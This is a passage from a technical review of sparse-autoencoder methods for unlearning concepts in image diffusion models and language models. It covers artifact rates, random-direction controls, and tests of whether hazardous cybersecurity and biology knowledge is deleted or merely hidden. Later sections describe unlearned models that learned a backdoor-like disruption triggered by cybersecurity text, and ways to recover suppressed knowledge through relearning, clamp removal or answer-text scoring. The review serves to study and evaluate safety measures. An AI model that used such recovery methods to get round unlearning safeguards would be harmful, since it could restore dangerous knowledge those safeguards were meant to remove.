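Artifacts became much rarer with all four SAEs, appearing in 16.3% of images with SAeUron's features, 15.5% with SAEmnesia's, 22.5% with G-SAE's and 8.0% on SDXL-Turbo. These rates come from a vision-language model, which seems to have understated the benefit. On a sample of 150 images, it detected artifacts in 39.5% of SAEmnesia's edited images and 14.0% of those with replaced patches. A majority of the 18 human judges found them in 90.7% and 10.0%, respectively. In a separate comparison, people preferred the replacement in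 885 of the 927 judgments that were not ties. They found both images bad in most of the 256 ties.

The gains in the UnlearnCanvas scores are smaller:

| SAE | Average with multipliers | Average with replacement | Unlearning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 82.29% | 84.35% | 87.16% → 85.37% |
| SAEmnesia | 91.51% | 93.45% | 94.65% → 91.37% |
| G-SAE | 89.94% | 95.33% | 78.14% → 94.02% |

The best result, 95.33%, is 3.82 points above the 91.51% that Cassano and colleagues give as the previous best for SAE methods, but the two results use different SAEs. With the same SAE, patch replacement adds 1.9 to 5.4 points, though with SAeUron and SAEmnesia it removes slightly less of the target. SAEParate nearly matches the new best at 95.12%, although it still edits features with negative multipliers. Nobody appears to have measured SAEParate's artifact rate or combined its features with patch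 replacement.

The claim that features locate concepts well also needs some qualification. When the method replaced only the patches that SAeUron's features detected, unlearning accuracy was 49.12%. Adding one ring of neighbouring patches raised it to 85.37%. The detected patches show where the object is, but they don't cover everything the model uses to draw it. Detection also varied by object. With SAeUron's features, the artifact rate fell from 98.0% to 3.9% for birds but only from 56.9% to 52.9% for dogs, and it stayed at 31.4% for humans. On SDXL-Turbo, unlearning accuracy was 13.92% with multipliers and 14.41% with replacement. Replacing patches is a cleaner way to remove a concept once the features have detected it, but it doesn't help when they fail to detect it.

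The artifact rates also cast doubt on some earlier successes. In SAEmnesia's nudity test with one feature, 98% of the edited images had artifacts. With patch replacement, this fell to 39.7%, and the detector found 27 exposed body parts instead of 47. The count of 47 came mostly from spoiled images, which may show few body parts because they show little that is recognizable.

### Public SAEs and scattered concepts

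SAEmnesia and SAEParate both need labels for the concepts during SAE training. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, instead use public general-purpose SAEs for four cross-attention blocks of SDXL-Turbo. Like the methods that train suppression into a language model, theirs changes the weights, so that the finished model doesn't need the SAE:

1. Compute a score much like SAeUron's for every feature in all four SAEs, and choose the block that contains the highest-scoring feature.
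2. In that block, select all features with at least a fifth of the highest score.
3. Run prompts about the concept through the model, multiply the top feature by a negative factor and the others by proportionally smaller ones, and record what the block's output would be after this change.
4. Train the block to produce the changed output on those prompts and its original output on other prompts.

Suppose the three best features have scores of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.005, and the factor is −2. The method multiplies the first by −2 and the second by −0.8. It leaves the third unchanged because its score is below 0.01.

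How well suppressing a single feature works depends on the concept. Suppressing feature 4913 alone removed nudity. For churches, Xiahou and colleagues suppressed each of the five most active features separately, and none of these tests fully removed the building. Churches combine towers, windows, arches and other parts that also occur elsewhere, so a general-purpose SAE is unlikely to learn a single feature for them. The method therefore suppresses several features together, but each additional feature increases the risk of affecting towers or windows that the model should keep.

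The share of images without the target was 36.34 percentage points higher than with the best competing method, averaged over four concepts and with SDXL-Turbo generating each image in one step. This average can hide a weak result on a single concept, such as churches. Part of the effect may also come from leaving out the SAE's error term rather than from editing the selected features. The target output in step 3 is the SAE's reconstruction without that term, so the block also learns to drop whatever the SAE failed to capture about those prompts. And because Xiahou and colleagues create the targets with negative factors, the training may teach the model to produce some of the abnormal activations that cause artifacts in other methods. Training a version on unedited reconstructions would show how much the feature edits contribute.

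### Applying the results to language models

The contrastive loss is the most promising idea to try on text because it doesn't need a label for every subject. Kim and colleagues tested it with only two labels, one for golden retrievers, which the model should forget, and one for 13 other breeds, which it should keep. SAEParate removed the retrievers from every image and kept 77.2% of the other breeds, while SAeUron removed 75.0% and kept 33.1%. A forget set on virology and a retain set on ordinary biology would have the same two-group structure.

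Each subject would need a new SAE, because the benefit is smaller for concepts without labels. When Kim and colleagues trained on half of the styles, SAEParate removed 97.0% of those but only 72.6% of the rest. SAeUron removed 99.8% and 51.0%, respectively. The image experiments are also close to a best case for any SAE. The training prompts covered exactly the objects and styles in the benchmark, with plenty of examples of each, whereas an SAE trained on web text gets very little data about culturing viruses.

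Out-of-range activations are probably a problem in language models too, since clamping adds a large multiple of a direction in the same way. Repeating the measurement only requires recording activations on the forget set before and after the edit and comparing their values and lengths. This would show whether a weaker clamp could remove the knowledge while keeping activations in range, or whether the clamp works only by pushing them out of range. The latter would fit the evidence that Cassano and colleagues' distinction between detection and editing also applies to language models.

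Patch replacement depends much more on the properties of images. Backgrounds contain many patches that can replace one another, and later denoising steps can smooth over a poor match. In a language model, replacing the activation of the word "virus" with that of a random word from the same question would often produce nonsense. Most of the information an image holds about a concept outside the detected patches seems to be in adjacent patches, so including one ring of neighbours covers it. In a language model, attention can copy information from a word to any later position, and every position in a short question about viruses may carry information about the subject. Diffusion language models also denoise repeatedly, but text lacks the spatial layout of an image.

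The standard of success also differs between image and language models. On the benchmark, an image model has unlearned horses if no horse appears in the picture. A language model can express the same dangerous fact in many ways, so the absence of one word or answer is much weaker evidence of unlearning.

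## Comparing selected features with random directions

When suppressing a set of features lowers a model's score on hazardous questions, the edit may have removed the knowledge or damaged the model so badly that it can't answer. Either can give a score near 25%. MMLU scores only partly distinguish these cases, because an edit that acts mainly on virology text can badly damage the model's computation on that text and leave other subjects intact. A random-direction control helps further. It repeats the intervention with directions chosen at random, and any effect they produce can't be due to what the selected directions represent. Korznikov and colleagues used random directions to test SAE quality scores rather than an actual edit.

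### Keeping the trigger and changing the direction

Farrell and colleagues suspected that their clamp might work much as RMU seems to, by detecting hazardous text and then overwriting the activation with a large vector. If so, the SAE's encoder would serve as a classifier for biology, and a large change to the activation in any direction would be enough. To test this, they paired each selected feature with a random feature from the same SAE and, whenever the selected feature fired, clamped the random one to a large negative value instead.

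In gemma-2-2b-it, replacing ten selected features at layer 3 with random directions made unlearning much worse, and the edit added more loss on web text. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the selected features at layer 9.

The gemma-2-2b-it result means that the selected directions have an effect that a push of similar size in a random direction doesn't. It doesn't show that the clamp removes knowledge, since the selected directions might just be ones along which answers to biology questions are easy to disrupt. In gemma-2b-it, the features only had to detect the subject, so a better detector could have made a difference, but a better decoder would not have.

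The gemma-2b-it result is even more surprising because Farrell and colleagues chose those features by their estimated effect on the correct answer, so the directions should have been unusually relevant. But their check for MMLU errors also favours features that rarely fire on MMLU questions, and a clamp that is rarely active on those questions does little harm there, whichever direction it uses.

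The two experiments used different models, layers, SAEs and selection rules, so it isn't clear which of these caused the difference. Clamping also changed the random features slightly less. A clamp at −20 lowers a feature's activation by 30 if it starts at 10, but by only 20 if the feature is random and inactive. At −100 the drops are 110 and 100, so this matters mainly for weak clamps.

### The LLaDA experiment

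Yunha Seo and Changhoon Kim made a more detailed comparison in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). They used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model that starts each answer as a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps. The unlearning target was the cybersecurity part of WMDP.

They trained SAEs with 65,536 features at layers 16, 24 and 30, and scored each feature by its mean squared activation on hacking-related texts minus the same quantity on WikiText. At each layer they took the 64 features with the highest scores and turned their directions into 64 perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $Q_\ell$. Then they fine-tuned the model with LoRA to minimise

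$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h_\ell Q_\ell\|_2^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCQ}}$$

The first term shrinks the part of the activation that lies along the selected directions, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The retain term trains the model to fill in masked words in ordinary text. The last term keeps the model's preferences among the options A to D unchanged on 461 MMLU questions. The approach is partly based on SSPU, but here the features determine what the training suppresses.

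There were two kinds of random control. One used 64 random (Gaussian) directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional activation space. The other used the directions of 64 features drawn at random from the same SAE. The second kind is useful because an SAE's directions tend to follow patterns in the model's activations, so suppressing any 64 of them might do more than suppressing arbitrary directions. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, the results were:

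| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 43.03% | 64.61% |
| Gaussian | 32.36% | 62.19% |
| Random SAE features | 30.23% | 61.69% |
| Selected SAE features | 26.82% | 60.34% |

Suppressing the selected features lowered the model's score on the targeted knowledge by 16 points, almost to chance, and its MMLU score by four points. Suppressing random SAE features produced 79% of the 16-point drop, and suppressing Gaussian directions produced 66%. Training with the retention terms alone left both scores almost unchanged, so suppression caused the drop, but most of it didn't depend on which directions Seo and Kim suppressed.

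Selection still had some effect. Cybersecurity accuracy was 5.5 points lower with the selected features than with Gaussian directions (95% interval 3.1 to 7.9), and 3.4 points lower than the average of three draws of random features, which differed from one another by less than a point. However, the extra harm extended beyond cybersecurity. The selected features also lowered MMLU accuracy the most, and they lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 60.96%, compared with 63.94% for Gaussian directions.

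### Selection over a range of strengths

An intervention that does more of everything may just be stronger. Seo and Kim therefore repeated the comparison at five strengths:

| $\lambda$ | Selected: cybersecurity | Selected: MMLU | Gaussian: cybersecurity | Gaussian: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 38.00% | 63.25% | 38.10% | 63.96% |
| 0.05 | 34.17% | 62.74% | 36.64% | 63.36% |
| 0.1 | 33.77% | 62.08% | 35.38% | 62.71% |
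| 0.2 | 26.82% | 60.34% | 32.36% | 62.19% |
| 0.4 | 25.36% | 54.10% | 25.87% | 58.22% |

At every strength, the selected features lowered both the MMLU and cybersecurity scores more than the random directions did. Comparing settings with the same MMLU score is fairer. Selected features at strength 0.05 and Gaussian directions at 0.1 scored within 0.03 points of each other on MMLU, and the selected features lowered the cybersecurity score by 1.2 points more. The 95% interval for that difference runs from 2.6 points more to 0.2 points less, and Seo and Kim found this pair of settings only after looking at the test results.

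The ranking changes at other settings. At the weakest setting, both methods lower the cybersecurity score by the same amount, but the selected features lower MMLU more. When the cybersecurity score is near chance, the selected features look better. They kept an MMLU score of 60.34% at a cybersecurity score of 26.82%, while linear interpolation between the two strongest Gaussian settings gives about 58.8% at the same cybersecurity score. Because the two curves cross and each point comes from a single training run, the sweep gives no general reason to prefer the selected features.

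### Empty answers

Selection looks best at settings where the model often writes nothing. Seo and Kim had the model generate answers to 100 of the cybersecurity questions. The unedited model always wrote something. With $\lambda$ at 0.2, 91% of the answers were empty after suppressing the selected features, and 90% after suppressing Gaussian directions. Even at the weakest setting, 28% and 34% were empty, respectively.

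Multiple-choice accuracy didn't reveal this because the scorer compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D at the answer position. It records the most probable letter as the model's choice, however low that probability is. If the four letters have probabilities of 0.10%, 0.05%, 0.04% and 0.03%, the scorer records A, even though the model has a 99.78% chance of producing something else. The actual median total probability of the four letters was 98% in the unedited model, 0.22% with the selected features and 0.43% with Gaussian directions.

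On the same 100 questions, the model with the selected features suppressed chose the right letter 27 times. For 24 of those questions, it wrote nothing when asked to generate an answer. A multiple-choice benchmark would count these correct choices as knowledge, even though the model no longer expressed it. The model's wrong choices are also poor evidence that it had forgotten anything.

The training may have encouraged this failure. The MMLU term compares only the relative probabilities of the four answer letters, so it doesn't change if all four become 400 times less likely. MMLU accuracy doesn't change either, so the 60.34% could come from a model that still answers general questions or from one that has mostly stopped answering those too. Seo and Kim did not measure the total letter probability on MMLU.

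### A feature that fires only on the forget set

A feature can separate the forget set perfectly and still be a bad direction to suppress. Seo and Kim prove this with a small algebraic construction, which is easy to see in two dimensions. Take a feature with direction (1, 0) whose activation is the first number in the model's activation if that is positive, and zero otherwise:

| Text | Model's activation | Feature activation | Squared length along (1, 0) |
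|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit (forget) | (2, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| History (retain) | (−5, 1) | 0 | 25 |
| Geography (retain) | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

This feature is an ideal target by its firing statistics because it fires only on the exploit text. But the model also uses the negative side of the same direction to tell history from geography. Removing the direction turns all three activations into (0, 1), so the model can no longer distinguish the two subjects it was supposed to keep. The direction also carries more of the retain set (13 on average) than of the forget set (4).

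Farrell's clamp would avoid this mistake because it does nothing where the feature is inactive. The risk applies to methods that take only the direction from the SAE. In Seo and Kim's training, the penalty acts on forget text, but the model also uses the altered weights to process text about history and geography, and the retention terms may not repair all the damage.

The mismatch also occurred in LLaDA. On texts not used to select them, the selected features fired more strongly on the forget set than on the retain set at the early, middle and late steps of writing an answer. But at the early and middle steps, activations on the retain texts had a larger share of their squared length along the selected directions. This may be partly because the SAE subtracts the average activation before encoding, while the penalty uses the raw activation.

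A feature that fires on the right text also doesn't necessarily influence the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both fire on the word "green" and promote words for green. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, inhibiting the first feature changed the answer to red, while inhibiting the second changed nothing. The second feature turned out to concern colour codes. Inhibiting it made the model give the code for blue when asked for the code for green.

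Anthropic's researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from their descriptions. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature. Its score improved to 0.381 when it also saw the later features that each one connects to. Ten groups are a small sample, but the result counts against the usual selection rules for unlearning, which rely entirely on which texts activate a feature.

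### Matching denoising steps, seeds and strength

LLaDA builds an answer step by step, so Seo and Kim also tried selecting separate features for early, middle and late steps. Early and late selections had a Jaccard overlap of 0.14 to 0.26, compared with about 0.5 for two selections for the same step based on different samples of the texts. An overlap of 0.5 means that about a third of the 64 features changed with the sample, which is a lot for a list that is supposed to identify a subject.

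One control assigned the same features to the wrong steps to test whether matching features to steps helped. Correct matching lowered cybersecurity accuracy by 0.7 points more than incorrect matching at one strength and by 0.4 points more at another, but both intervals included zero. Although the features' activity did change across steps, using those changes brought no clear benefit.

A later set of runs addressed two weaknesses of the main experiment, which used one training seed and gave every method the same $\lambda$. Equal values of $\lambda$ don't mean equal pressure. The selected directions held about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much of the activations' squared length as Gaussian ones, so the penalty on them started out stronger. In a matched control, Seo and Kim raised the Gaussian penalty to compensate:

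$$\lambda_{\text{Gaussian}} = \lambda\,\sqrt{\frac{E_{\text{selected}}}{E_{\text{Gaussian}}}}$$

where $E$ is the average squared length of the activation along each set of directions. These are averages over three seeds, with a base $\lambda$ of 0.025 and about half as much training as before:

| Directions suppressed | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 43.02% | 64.61% |
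| Selected SAE features | 41.17% | 63.64% |
| Random SAE features | 42.52% | 63.64% |
| Gaussian | 41.10% | 63.52% |
| Gaussian, matched | 40.52% | 63.34% |

At the same MMLU score, the selected features removed 1.35 points more than random SAE features, but no more than Gaussian directions. The main experiment had ranked the two random controls the other way round, with random SAE features removing more than Gaussian directions. A study with only one of these controls could have concluded that selection helps or that it doesn't, depending on which control it used.

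All the effects in this table are small. RMU and three other fine-tuning methods had even smaller effects, scoring within half a point of the unedited model. RMU has worked far better elsewhere, so this is probably due to the settings, which Seo and Kim did not tune to a common budget.

Poor SAEs might also explain the weak results. Seo and Kim no longer had full records of how they trained the original SAEs, so they trained a new one at layer 16 and repeated part of the experiment with a single seed. The selected features did better this time. Cybersecurity accuracy was 40.21% with them and 42.61% with matched Gaussian directions, while MMLU was about 63.7% in both cases.

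Even this advantage is doubtful in written answers. On 25 questions, 72% of the answers were in a valid format when the selected features were suppressed, compared with 88% for the Gaussian control. When a more lenient grader also accepted choices given within an explanation, the model with suppressed features got 40% right, the same as the unedited model. Some of the apparent forgetting may have been a change in how the model phrased its answers, although 25 questions are too few to be sure. A stronger setting lowered the lenient score to 24%, but it left 28% of the answers empty.

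### Simple directions and plain neurons

Beating random directions is a low bar, since there are cheaper ways to find a meaningful one. The forget and retain sets already provide labels, so one can subtract the average activation on one from the average on the other:

$$v = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[h]$$

This difference in means needs no SAE, and it did better than SAE features on the steering benchmark that Arad and colleagues used. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) reported average scores of 0.239 for difference in means and 0.165 for SAE features, out of a maximum of 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Wu and colleagues also found that picking the SAE feature that best detected each concept improved detection but not steering.

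Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that these results understate how well SAEs work. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", by measuring each feature's precision and recall as a classifier. They also required a minimum output score, the measure from Arad and colleagues, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. Features chosen this way came close to LoRA fine-tuning on AxBench but did worse than prompting.

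That pipeline keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so it measures how well an SAE steers towards concepts for which it has a good feature. Someone who has to remove virology knowledge from a model can't switch to a concept that the SAE represents better. The more useful lesson for unlearning is that labelled data and separate tuning can make a big difference, so a comparison should give the SAE and its competitors the same amount of both.

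In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose individual neurons by what activates them and what they add to the model's output. They found that these neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The paper, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also uses neurons to examine models after unlearning.

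This seems to conflict with the usual argument for SAEs, which is that a neuron responds to many unrelated things. Most of the evidence for that concerns what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes, and found that it adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on seemingly unrelated texts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and about who wrote the last of the four Gospels, but it adds "John" in both. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, so a short list of neurons might miss as much as a short list of features.

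None of these steering studies compared how well the methods remove hazardous knowledge, and reversing a direction that makes a model talk about viruses won't necessarily make the model forget them. Still, the results are a reason to include these baselines in unlearning experiments, where they remain rare.

Comparisons between selected features and random directions have to cover several steering strengths, because a direction's effect can change in kind as the strength increases. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different behaviour at each of four strengths. Hewitt also constructed two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. Ordinary SAE features may be more predictable than vectors optimised to produce these effects, but testing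 ten features one at a time at a clamp of −20 doesn't show what clamping all ten together at −100 will do.

### A minimal set of controls

Four comparisons would cover most of the alternative explanations. The right-hand column gives the conclusion if the control removes as much hazardous knowledge as the selected features do, for the same loss of other knowledge:

| Control | Meaning of an equal result |
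|---|---|
| The whole procedure with no features suppressed | Reconstruction error or the extra training causes the effect |
| The same trigger with random directions | The features work only as detectors |
| The selected directions on random tokens, equally often | Detecting the subject adds nothing |
| The difference in means, with the same trigger | The SAE's directions add nothing to what the labelled texts provide |

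The random directions should include both Gaussian directions and randomly chosen SAE features, because the two gave different results on LLaDA. The comparison also needs many random sets. If selection made no difference, the selected set would beat all the random sets 25% of the time with three sets, but only 5% of the time with 19. Testing many sets takes little compute when features are clamped, because clamping requires no retraining.

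Each version of the model should also generate full answers to hazardous questions and to harmless ones on related subjects. If the selected features outperform the controls only at edit strengths where most answers are empty or garbled, they are only a more efficient way to break the model. If empty answers appear only on hazardous questions, the edit works like a filter and should be compared with a detector that triggers refusals. The results would support the selected features if they outperform every control while the model still writes readable answers and gets the related harmless questions right.

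## Whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

A model can write readable text, answer harmless questions correctly and fail every hazardous one while the hazardous knowledge is still in its weights. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call the outcome deletion if a method removes the representations of the unwanted subject from every layer, and suppression if the middle layers still encode the subject and it is missing only from the output.

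The usual definition of unlearning considers only a model's outputs, so it doesn't distinguish between removing knowledge and hiding it. Hiding the knowledge would count as perfect unlearning if the outputs matched those of a model retrained without the data. That standard is adequate if people can only ask the model questions. If they can also train it further or read its activations, they may find knowledge that doesn't appear in its outputs.

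### What each family of methods can claim

Farrell's clamp, its conditional versions and Guardrails delete nothing, because they all leave the model's weights unchanged, and the layers before the clamp process text about viruses exactly as before. Muhamed and colleagues write in their ethics statement that Guardrails makes unwanted output less likely but doesn't guarantee complete removal, and that "subtle traces" might persist. This understates what remains, since removing the clamp restores the original model. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that, with full access to a model's internals, they could restore nearly all the answers suppressed by clamping while the clamped features stayed suppressed.

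Methods that train the suppression into the weights could in principle delete knowledge, but their losses don't measure whether they do. CRISP's unlearning loss falls as features activate less on the forget set, even if knowledge remains in the reconstruction error or in layers that CRISP doesn't measure. The method that made Stephen King unknown to a model stops training once the model treats his name as unfamiliar. The model could still retain facts about his novels that it can recall without his name.

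The case for deletion is strongest for PISCES, because it rewrites the vectors that seem to store the facts. But much of the knowledge evidently survived, since further training on text without the test answers brought it back. The rest may be gone, or it may reappear with more training.

| Methods | What they change | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Clamps, Guardrails | Activations, while the model runs | Suppression |
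| CRISP, SSPU, the "unknown name" method | Weights, by training | Suppression that stays in the released weights |
| PISCES | Weights, by direct editing | Deletion of part of the knowledge, at most |

The second row assumes that the developer merges the change into the weights. Anyone who received CRISP's correction as a separate file could leave it out, just as they could leave out a clamp. The developer would also have to apply the unlearning before first releasing the model. The language-model experiments mostly use Gemma and Llama, whose original weights are already public, so they test the methods but don't stop anyone from using the original models.

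### One French feature

*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) examined the difference between suppression and deletion using language ability, which is easy to test in several ways. The study suppressed features specific to one language in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, then measured how well the model could produce, understand and translate that language. Suppressing a single French feature stopped the model from producing French, but its comprehension of French and its MMLU scores remained intact.

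Someone who tested the model only by asking it to write French would have concluded that its knowledge of French was gone. The study infers that SAE edits bias a model's output without changing its knowledge, and suggests that other edits to activations or neurons, and perhaps fine-tuning, might work the same way.

One language feature is a narrow basis for such a broad conclusion. A single feature might control which language a model writes in. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one feature at one layer switched the output of two Gemma models to another language in up to 90% of cases, while largely preserving the meaning. Comprehension seems to depend on other features. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) used SAE features to show that models often represent the same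 grammatical concept in the same way across quite different languages. Selecting a feature because it is specific to French leaves out these shared features, so it's unsurprising that comprehension survived.

Facts don't appear to have a switch of this kind. For 15 of 18 facts, Shone and Dunlap had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before a model got the fact wrong, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Neurons and SAE features are different units, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with one French feature. But ablation, which usually means setting a feature to zero, was enough to stop the French output, whereas Farrell and colleagues found zeroing too weak to remove answers about biology.

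The tests also measure different things. WMDP questions are multiple choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, which is closer to understanding French than to writing it. The biology clamps made models fail at this, so they impaired more than the French edit did, although they may have done so by disrupting how the model processes the question.

The French study is most useful as a test design. With an invented author, for example, a researcher could test separately whether the model can state the author's birthplace, pick it from a list, and use it to answer a question about the author's first language. If an edit stops the model only from stating the birthplace, it has hidden the fact rather than removed it.

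### Letters and answer texts

In November 2026, Anthropic published a broader test by Shone and Dunlap. As part of their work on neurons, they audited publicly released models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

The audit compares two ways of marking the same questions. The usual way takes the most probable of the letters A to D. The other way removes the letters and compares how probable the model finds the text of each answer. In its simplest form, with $a_{k,t}$ for token $t$ of answer $k$, the model's choice is

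$$\hat k = \arg\max_{k} \sum_t \log p(a_{k,t} \mid \text{question},\ a_{k,1}, \dots, a_{k,t-1})$$

Suppose a question asks which port secure web traffic uses, and the options are 80, 443, 22 and 25. After unlearning, a model might answer A to this and every other question, which gives it a score near 25%. But if it assigns a 3% probability to "443" as the next text, 1% to "80" and less to the others, it still ranks the right answer first. To choose a letter, the model must also link the answer to its label, and unlearning can break that link while leaving the knowledge intact.

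According to 凤凰网, some of the 23 audited models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter. When Shone and Dunlap compared the answer texts instead, 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

A model that had lost the knowledge would answer about a quarter of the questions correctly by chance. It would probably do somewhat better, because the answers can contain clues, as they do in the biology questions. The best baseline would be a similar model that had never been trained on text about cybersecurity. Still, clues like these are unlikely to account for a majority of correct answers in 14 models.

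The other nine models may not have deleted any knowledge. The audit found two broad patterns. In some models, the answer seems to form partway through the network but is then outranked near the end. Others seem to have learned something like a backdoor, in which cybersecurity text triggers a disruption of the model's internal computation. 凤凰网 reports that the methods with the most impressive letter scores belong to this second group. This disruption could also scramble the ranking of the answer texts, so a model might fail both tests with its knowledge intact.

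The methods that the article names include gradient ascent and several other kinds of fine-tuning, and it describes none of them as an SAE method. The audit is therefore evidence about unlearning in general. It bears on SAE methods mainly because the second pattern closely resembles Guardrails, which explicitly detects a subject and then disrupts the computation. These models seem to have learned to do something similar through training.

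The same comparison would be easy to run on CRISP, which produces an ordinary set of weights. With a clamp, the result would be harder to interpret. The natural-selection feature in Farrell's experiment fired mainly on the correct option. If such a feature fires at the start of an answer, the clamp changes the activations the model uses to predict the rest. The correct answer could then get a low probability because it triggers the clamp, even if the model's knowledge is intact.

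Ranking answer texts is also a poor measure of what a user would get. It only compares four given texts with one another, so the right one can come first even if the model would almost never write it. The same weakness let models whose answers were mostly empty score above chance when they had to choose a letter. A high text score is good evidence that information remains, but checking whether it appears in the model's output requires reading generated answers.

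### SAE features as the measuring tool

Jang and colleagues used SAEs to test other people's unlearning methods on image classifiers, where the task is to forget one class, such as birds in CIFAR-10 or gas pumps in ImageNette. For each class, they chose the 20 or 40 features with the best combination of precision and recall. Suppressing these features cut accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by at most about half a point, so the original classifier clearly relied on them to recognize the class.

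They then applied 12 unlearning methods and gave each resulting model pictures of the forgotten class. While the model processed a picture, they brought the class's features back using values from the original classifier. If the model recognised the class again, they counted the method as suppression. These are some of the results at layer 10, near the end of the network:

| Method | Birds: after unlearning | Birds: features restored | Gas pumps: after unlearning | Gas pumps: features restored |
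|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 0% | 99.4% | 0% | 99.0% |
| RandomLabel | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For eight of the 12 methods, accuracy at this layer returned to above 80% on both classes. For the other four, it did not exceed 48.3% at any layer tested. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress knowledge, and that deleting it requires changing the middle layers directly, as EU-K does by resetting layers.

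The strangest result is in the first row, where retraining without the forget set fails this test almost completely, even though it is the ideal that other methods try to imitate. Jang and colleagues explain that they retrained from a checkpoint already trained on ImageNet-21K, a large general collection of images, and that features from this earlier training survive. If so, the result is a warning for language models, because retraining only the last stage leaves in place whatever the model learned before it.

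But a model that has never been trained on a picture labelled "bird" should be unable to match birds to the correct output, even if it can represent them very well. The result may instead come from the strength of the intervention. Jang and colleagues moved each feature by ten times the difference between the two models, so a feature with a value of 0 in the retrained model and 2 in the original is set to 20. Such extreme activations may not resemble any of the retained classes, which could leave the unused label with the highest score. Restoring the features of a different class, or random ones, would show whether this happens, but Jang and colleagues report no such control.

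The test also takes its information about the bird from the original classifier. A positive result shows that the later layers still connect these features with the old label, but not that the unlearned model still produces the features by itself. A reset can mislead in the opposite direction. If it affects only layers after the one tested, the reset layers can't use the bird features, so accuracy stays at zero even if the features are intact, which would be suppression by Jang and colleagues' own definition. A simple additional check would be whether the features fire on pictures of birds in the unlearned model without information from the original classifier.

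Jang and colleagues themselves urge caution about SAEs as a measuring tool. The features an SAE finds depend on settings such as its size and sparsity, and may not capture everything the model does. They also cite Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs extract features even from randomly initialised models, and suggest trying other interpretability methods as well.

If restoring a few features brings a class back, and controls have ruled out a generic effect, even an imperfect SAE has found evidence that the model retained the knowledge. If the class does not come back, the knowledge may be gone, or it may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. An SAE is therefore least reliable for certifying deletion, which is what a regulator or customer would most want from it. Using the same SAE to unlearn and to verify would be even less reliable, because the test would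 miss the same knowledge as the edit.

Similar doubts apply to tests that look only at outputs. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) examines SAE methods for suppressing personal information. It compares them with random interventions that leave the text equally coherent, to test whether the number of leaked email addresses falls because of the selected features or whether any disturbance of the activations would have the same effect. It also cites work on Llama 3.1 in which the effects of steering with SAE features varied considerably with the layer, strength and context. Because of this sensitivity, SAE steering needs to be checked on the particular model and layer before anyone uses it to judge an unlearning method.

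### Relearning

Another way to look for hidden knowledge is to train the unlearned model briefly on some facts, then test it on others that nobody could deduce from them. If the model recovers those other facts, they must still have been in the weights. If the training included the test answers, a higher score would show only that the model can learn. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger ran a test with separate facts in 2024, and accuracy on those facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网.

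Muhamed and colleagues ran a test of the first kind on Guardrails. They fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it on the WMDP biology questions for ten epochs and compared several forms of protection:

| Protection | WMDP biology accuracy during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| RMU alone | Rises quickly, and ends above the fine-tuned original model |
| Guardrails, applied after fine-tuning | Rises slowly |
| Guardrails, active during fine-tuning | Near chance for about six epochs, then recovers |
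| Guardrails, active during and after | Near chance through the seventh epoch |
| RMU, with Guardrails applied after fine-tuning | Near chance throughout |

Guardrails was tested on the assumption that attackers can query the model but can't directly change its weights. Since the test involves fine-tuning, it best fits a company that trains a model on its customers' data and keeps control of the result. The company can keep Guardrails running whatever the customers submit. None of these results would apply to an attacker who has the weights, because they could switch Guardrails off.

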